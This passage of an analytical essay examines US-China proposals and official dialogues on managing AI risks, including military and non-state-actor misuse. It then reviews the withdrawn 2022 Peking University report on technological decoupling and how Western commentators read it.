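Qi also wants the two countries to support international rules through the United Nations and the "P5", the five permanent members of the Security Council. He expects strong resistance and a low starting point, but he thinks even a bare principle would be worth supporting. His example is that armed forces should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways, which almost any government could sign without changing what it does.

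Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, makes more concrete suggestions in the report by Xiao and colleagues. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Experts could also go through nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step to identify the risks that AI brings at each stage. This review would cover the earlier steps that the 2024 statement leaves out. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

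Qi suggests, very cautiously, that the two sides might "perhaps even, in the future" share some of their methods for testing and validating military systems, along with limited information about the safety of algorithms. Methods are easier to share than results, because an army could explain how it checks whether a target-recognition program works in fog without revealing how often its own program fails.

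Qi believes each country already has some restraints to build on. A Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for appropriate human judgment, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before deployment. He describes China's approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but the documents he cites are a governance initiative and a position paper that urge all countries to be prudent. He names no Chinese rule that binds the People's Liberation Army's own weapons developers. Until Beijing publishes one, American officials will have little to compare their procedures with.

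### Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals

Qi's proposals on non-state actors first appeared in English in January 2026, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, which he wrote with Kyle Chan, Michael O'Hanlon and Zheng Lefeng. His part also appears in a 2026 Chinese report from CISS, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. In that report he also signed as deputy director of a centre for international security and peace studies.

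He argues that the worst dangers come from capable technology in badly governed places. For example, an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. He therefore prefers better enforcement and technical safeguards to broad restrictions on who may have advanced AI.

He thinks cooperation has to meet three conditions. It should deal with specific problems, such as AI-assisted intrusions into hospital networks, without requiring the two countries to agree on political values. It should also grow in small steps, and it should not hold back poorer countries' development. Early steps could include similar safeguards to stop AI models from giving dangerous chemical and biological answers, limited exchanges between regulators and research institutes, and joint scenario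 exercises in unofficial talks.

This is probably the easiest area to start in, because neither government has to limit its own armed forces. But Qi may put too much weight on local conditions. In the same Chinese report, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes a December 2025 RAND study which found that three AI models from 2024 could give fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering a live virus. As models supply more of the know-how, a terrorist depends less on finding it elsewhere. Xiao also discusses the argument that users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. If they can, that would weaken Qi's plan for matching safeguards.

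American officials have emphasized access more. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Beijing might accept that aim but object if Washington used it to justify wider export controls.

### Secrecy, verification and mistrust

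Sun expects military cooperation to remain difficult because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness, neither side can easily verify the other's promises, and trust is low. He would strengthen agreed principles and leave substantive military talks for later. Qi is more ambitious and wants the two governments to consider treating military AI as a core security issue, on a par with nuclear weapons.

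Talks on AI risk also face obstacles that nuclear arms control talks didn't. Competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out, so more people have to take part. Experts also disagree widely about how fast and how far AI will advance.

Qi accepts that awareness of a common danger will not by itself stop the cycle of suspicion. In his Chinese essay on non-state actors, he proposes building trust "through practice rather than declarations" (translated). Each side would try a small, well-defined exchange, see how the other behaves, and then decide whether to do more. This resembles his 2021 argument that rivals can cooperate without much trust when they expect to meet again. He also wants unofficial dialogues to continue and officials to make more use of the findings.

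This answer is sensible for small exchanges, because a side that shares a testing method and gets nothing back has lost little and can stop. It works much less well for limits on weapons, where a single hidden violation could matter a great deal, and Qi doesn't explain how to verify such limits. That may be why his 2026 essays drop the bans he listed in 2021.

### What the governments have agreed

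Official talks on AI began before Qi wrote any of these papers. Xi and Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to set up a dialogue, and officials held the first meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Unofficial talks between Tsinghua and Brookings helped prepare it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority*.

The presidents made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima on November 16, 2024. Qi's June 2026 essay misdates it to December, though his 2025 article has the right date. Zheng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, calls the agreement largely symbolic, but thinks it showed the two countries could still agree on risks humanity cannot bear. The official dialogue had made no real progress by then, and it stalled. Zheng blames disagreements over technology and security, and the change of government in Washington.

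Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive the dialogue. The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to create a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

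On November 10 Bessent linked the next talks to a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

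Much of this resembles Qi's list, but that doesn't show that he influenced it. His 2025 article cites a June 2024 American proposal for an AI incident hotline, so the idea predates the article. The official plan also has a different focus. Bessent runs the Treasury, the September session was part of the trade talks, and the testing he described is for models before release. None of this shows that the channel will cover the military systems that most concern Qi.

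The agreement also complicates Qi's theory. In 2025 he gave large language models as an example of racing, and a year later the two governments were planning to warn each other about incidents involving advanced models while still competing to build better ones. Qi could reply that the risks have become easier to identify, but if he can reclassify a case once the outcome is known, almost no outcome would count against the theory. It seems better to apply it to particular risks than to whole technologies, because China and the United States can race to build the most capable model and still both want to know when one is out of control.

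EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, public statements didn't make clear how serious an incident had to be before one side alerted the other, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert. Qi's template would help with the content of a message, but he doesn't say how serious an anomaly has to be before a government should send one.

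## Who loses from technological separation: the withdrawn 2022 report and its Western readers

While diplomats looked for AI risks that China and the United States could manage together, the two governments were also separating their technology sectors through export controls, limits on investment, and restrictions on student and research exchanges. This separation is usually called decoupling. On January 30, 2022, the institute posted a report concluding that both countries would lose from it and that China might lose more.

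The report, *China-US Strategic Competition in Technology: Analysis and Prospects*, ran to about 7,600 Chinese characters, or eight pages. Normile (2022) described it as a shortened version of an interim study in the *Science* article *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses*. Wang Jisi oversaw the study, and a doctoral student and two research assistants contributed, although Asia Times reports five people besides Wang.

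The report compared China and the United States in information technology, AI and aerospace. It concluded that China trailed the United States in most fields, was level in a few and led in very few. Chinese scientists published many papers, but fewer of the original and highly cited ones. Chinese inventors filed more patents than Americans, but their patents were of lower quality and companies turned fewer of them into products.

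The institute took the report down within days. The Carter Center's U.S.-China Perception Monitor lists an archived copy under the Chinese title. The closest thing to an English edition is an article Wang published under his own name a year later, *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023). It covers the same three fields and reaches the same conclusion about them, but it doesn't say that China would lose more.

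### The argument about AI

According to the report, the United States led in computing power because American companies had the best AI chips. Wang explains in his article why this would be hard to change. China had many chip companies, but they were not strong, and they depended on foreign suppliers for basic equipment, such as the machines used to print circuits onto silicon. He thought breakthroughs "may be unrealistic in the near term".

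The report also put the United States ahead in algorithms, but Wang saw only limited gaps in models and algorithms, none as large as a generation, because researchers in both countries share much of their software openly. He thought the American advantage was in original research.

China's strength was data, and its large databases had helped it lead in face recognition, speech recognition and computer vision, which specialists call "perception AI". Wang adds medical imaging to these fields, and credits the United States with the lead in drug research and military uses of AI.

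The report found that Chinese ministries and companies had trouble shaping international technical standards for AI. Wang writes that this was partly China's fault because its government agencies didn't coordinate, so its representatives took different positions in different international bodies. He also accuses Washington of opposing every Chinese proposal and of trying to build an alliance of democracies that would keep Chinese AI out of foreign markets.

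The figures on talent drew the most attention. As Asia Times reports them, 34% of China's top AI students stayed in China and 56% went to the United States. Of those who studied AI in the United States, 88% remained there and 10% returned to China. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* describes the 88% as those who found employment after graduating. The two versions agree if the jobs were in the United States.

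The last two percentages, 88 and 10, make the loss look worse than it was. If all four figures describe the same group, then out of a hundred top students, 56 go to America, about 49 of them stay there, and about six return. Together with the 34 who never left, that gives China around 40, compared with America's 49. This is still a serious loss of people whom Chinese schools and universities have trained.

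The researchers concluded that decoupling would hurt China where it was weakest. They thought Washington had not yet decided how far to go but had largely agreed on cutting China off in chipmaking and AI. Only low-technology or low-value-added industries would stay linked. A US alliance with the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would make it harder for China to buy the same things elsewhere. They recommended spending more on research, doing more to keep skilled people, and continuing academic exchange with other countries.

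### Does the weaker country lose more?

Most of the report's evidence shows that China was behind, not that it would lose more from separation. How much a country loses depends on how much it relies on the other side, and it can be far behind without relying on its rival very much. Wang's account of aerospace illustrates this. He calls the United States the absolute leader in space technology, but American law had already cut off most cooperation, so China would lose little from further decoupling there. It would lose a great deal in civil aviation, where it still bought whole aircraft and essential parts from Western companies.

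AI resembled both cases. Chinese developers depended heavily on American chips but less on American algorithms, because anyone could read the published research. The conclusion that China would lose more therefore rests mainly on computing power and talent.

The report's three fields, information technology, AI and aerospace, are all areas of American strength. A study of batteries, solar panels and minerals would have produced a different balance. The report did mention Chinese advantages in 5G networks, port machinery and transport. But Wang later called the three fields "a fair sampling" of the two countries' overall strength, which seems too generous to the United States.

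The China Project, which otherwise admired the report, objected that it left out global supply chains and said too little about markets, legal protection for inventions, and trust. The omission of supply chains is the most important. An advanced chip might combine an American design, Dutch machinery and a Taiwanese factory, so the losses from separation don't depend on Washington and Beijing alone. If the other suppliers refuse to join American controls, China can buy from them and American companies lose the sales. The report addresses part of this problem when it warns about an alliance, but it doesn't estimate how likely the allies were to cooperate.

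Normile notes that the published text had no supporting data, so readers could not check how the researchers had weighed the losses. Later evidence supports part of their argument. A study summarised by VoxChina used patents to measure how closely the two countries' technologies were connected. Decoupling was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. This correlation doesn't prove that decoupling caused the harm or show which country loses more.

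Even if the report was right, its conclusion could support opposite policies. Suppose the United States loses 2 units from decoupling and China loses 5. An American who cares about prosperity would oppose decoupling because of that loss, but one who cares mainly about staying ahead of China might favour it, since America gains 3 relative to China. The researchers wanted to show that separation was a bad idea, but a hawk in Washington could have read the same conclusion as proof that separation worked.

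### The forecast in late 2026

The prediction about American policy was largely accurate. In October 2022, about eight months after the report, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery to China, areas where the researchers had said there was already agreement in Washington.

They didn't foresee how much of the separation would come from Beijing. By the autumn of 2025, China's internet regulator was again telling companies not to buy chips from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Wang came closer to predicting this in 2023, when he wrote that American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance might together produce "two-way decoupling".

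The report also predicted that China would narrow the gap in more fields and become self-sufficient in some core technologies, but would remain "a long way off" from surpassing the United States across the board, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. In AI, China has narrowed the gap faster than the report's tone suggested. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American models. Wang's remark about limited gaps in software therefore looks more accurate than his institute's gloomier summary.

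Open-weight models also don't fit the prediction that only low-technology industries would stay linked. An American company can build a product on a Chinese model without buying anything from China, and export controls on chips don't prevent this. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (August 2026) mentions reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models altogether.

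Computing power is still the clearest American advantage. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, one of Qi Haotian's co-authors on non-state actors, described American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He thought the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing power and a race to artificial general intelligence. Chinese makers of chip equipment were still behind foreign suppliers in most categories.

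The argument about talent has held up less well. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that researchers at the Hoover Institution and Stanford found almost all of DeepSeek's team was based in China. This shows that a Chinese laboratory could get close to the frontier without bringing most of its staff home from America, though one company isn't enough to show that the general flow of people has reversed.

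None of this proves that decoupling has done China little harm. Chinese laboratories might have been level with American ones, or ahead, if they had been free to buy the best chips. Measuring the loss would require comparing China's position in 2026 with the one it would have reached without the controls, which nobody can observe.

American losses have also become easier to see. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that policymakers should now worry about falling behind, and that the most important remedy is to restore the inflow of foreign talent. The claim that China loses more still looks right for chips, but for AI as a whole it is much less certain than in 2022, especially if skilled Chinese researchers stop going to the United States.

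### From counting losses to preparing for pressure

Zhao Minghao, the institute's fellow at Fudan University, took a different approach in *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens*, an essay the institute reposted in March 2024 (Zhao, 2024). He uses "geotechnology" to mean the way technology and rivalry between major powers affect each other, and describes three sides of it.

A country's technological level affects its wealth, its armed forces and its appeal abroad, so governments now treat technology as a matter of national security. Large private companies have also become independent actors. During the war in Ukraine, for example, SpaceX's Starlink network and satellite images from Planet Labs affected the fighting. Governments also form technology alliances to coordinate export controls, share intelligence and try to set the standards that everyone else will have to follow.

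Zhao thinks American aims had grown. He cites Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted to widen the lead over competitors as much as possible instead of just keeping it. Zhao infers that Washington might even try to reverse some of China's existing progress. He concludes that China must prepare for more pressure and make its own development sustainable.

The 2022 report treated decoupling partly as a choice that both sides could still regret, while Zhao treats American pressure as a condition China has to live with. He doesn't compare the two countries' strengths or say who would lose more. That made his essay safer to publish but less useful to anyone trying to judge how well China could withstand the pressure.

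This isn't a change in the institute's position, since Zhao didn't write the 2022 report and first published his essay on the website China-US Focus. But the institute's agenda did broaden. Its September 2025 seminar on technology competition covered critical minerals, a field in which the United States depends on China. People discussing those minerals are less likely to treat China only as the vulnerable side. The published list of topics doesn't show what the participants concluded.

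The institute also kept following the report's advice about academic exchange. Its 2023 talks with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) contributed to *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy, 2024), which thanks Wang Jisi and Yu Tiejun for their leadership. The institute's exchanges are a reason for some caution about the report's frankness. Admitting weakness in public was risky, but its scholars also had an interest in showing that China needed exchanges with America.

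### How the report disappeared

The institute posted the report on a Sunday, just before the Lunar New Year and five days before the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing. Media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States reported on it on Tuesday and Wednesday, and on Thursday it disappeared from the institute's website, according to Asia Times. On Friday the South China Morning Post tried to open it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform, and found a notice that the author had deleted it.

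The China Project says the report was online for less than a day, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts unless one copy was removed before the other. Thursday is the more likely date for the removal from the website, because Asia Times gives a sequence of events and Normile also says the report was removed less than a week after publication.

The institute gave no reason for the withdrawal, and neither it nor Wang replied to *Science*. The WeChat notice suggests that the institute's own account removed the text, but it doesn't show whether an official had asked it to.

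Foreign analysts have therefore had to guess why the report was withdrawn. Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy then at Duke University, told *Science* that the reasons were probably political, because it looked bad for a Peking University report to call China vulnerable. The China Project agreed that the admission of weakness played a part, but thought the greater problem was that the report raised the question of whether China could find its own technological path once it no longer had the United States to follow. That question also cast doubt on the national plans for self-reliance.

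Wang's 2023 article suggests that the report's problem went beyond admitting weakness. He repeated most of the admissions a year later, in some detail and under his own name, but in English, on a site for foreign readers, and without the sentence about China losing more. That sentence contradicted what Chinese state media were telling the public. In 2022 an opinion article on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*, stressed that American companies and universities expected decoupling to harm the United States. That November a Xinhua analysis said that more than 80% of Chinese students abroad had returned after finishing their studies since 2012. The figure covers all subjects, so it is compatible with the report's 10% for AI, but it gives a very different impression.

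The most likely explanation for the withdrawal is perhaps a combination of a blunt sentence in Chinese, headlines abroad about China losing, and the timing in the week of the Olympics, but this is also a guess. Asia Times reported commentators as saying that academic reports on technology don't usually need approval from the Party's propaganda department before publication. If so, the institute may have misjudged how much attention the report would get.

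### What Western readers made of it

The removal made the report famous. *Science*, the Hong Kong press and the American technology site Protocol all covered it. In Protocol's article, *A report detailed the tech gap between China and the U.S* (Shen Lu, 2022), Emily Weinstein of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, discussed why the report had disappeared. No other work by the institute that touches on AI seems to have received as much attention in the West.

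Some coverage made the findings sound more certain than they were. In Normile's translation, the report says that China's losses "may be greater at present". The headline of Lo's *Tech war*, the South China Morning Post's first article on the subject, says that Beijing "will come out of decoupling worse off". Scimia's *Beijing risks losing tech war with Washington* presented a comparison of losses as a forecast of defeat. In March 2023 the economics writer Noah Smith attributed the report on Twitter to "China's top university", although the university as a whole had not taken a position.

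Western analysts liked the report partly because it helped them answer colleagues who thought China was about to win. Less than two months earlier, Harvard's Belfer Center had published *The Great Tech Rivalry* (2021), which argued that China already led in some technologies and would overtake the United States in others if current trends continued. The China Project thought that such studies had long exaggerated Chinese strength, that the Peking University report might exaggerate Chinese weakness, and that the truth was somewhere in the middle. For AI, events over the next four years support that judgment fairly well.

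*Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States* (Engelke and Weinstein, 2023), a memo for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is the clearest case of treating the report as Beijing's view. It states that Beijing views technology as the "main arena" of competition with the United States, and cites only the withdrawn report for this. Weinstein had discussed the removal a year earlier, so she knew that the text was hardly official policy, but a reader who doesn't check the footnote wouldn't know this.

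The phrase may not be Chinese in origin. The Belfer Center quotes the director of the CIA using it about competition with China, so the institute's researchers could have been describing how Americans saw the rivalry. The report is also poor evidence of what the leadership thinks, since the institute withdrew it. Beijing surely does care a great deal about technology, and the memo cites better evidence of this from Chinese policy documents.

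Later the same memo cites Wang's 2023 article, correctly describing it as the opinion of an "influential Peking University scholar". The memo therefore presents two versions of much the same analysis, one as the view of the Chinese state and the other as the view of an individual who doubts that China will catch up quickly. It also cites Yao Yang, another Peking University scholar, who thought that China had reacted to decoupling with too much emphasis on self-reliance. Its source for his argument is Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary.

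It is hard to find clear examples of Western policy papers that rely on Qi Haotian's or Li Chen's work on AI. Qi reaches English readers mostly by writing in English, publishing with Brookings, or contributing to collections that Tsinghua's CISS translates itself. Western translators have also looked elsewhere for Chinese thinking on technological rivalry. CSIS, for example, translated *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists from outside the institute. They doubted that Washington could effectively reduce its dependence on China, because U.S. allies disagreed about how far to go and American businesses had too much at stake.
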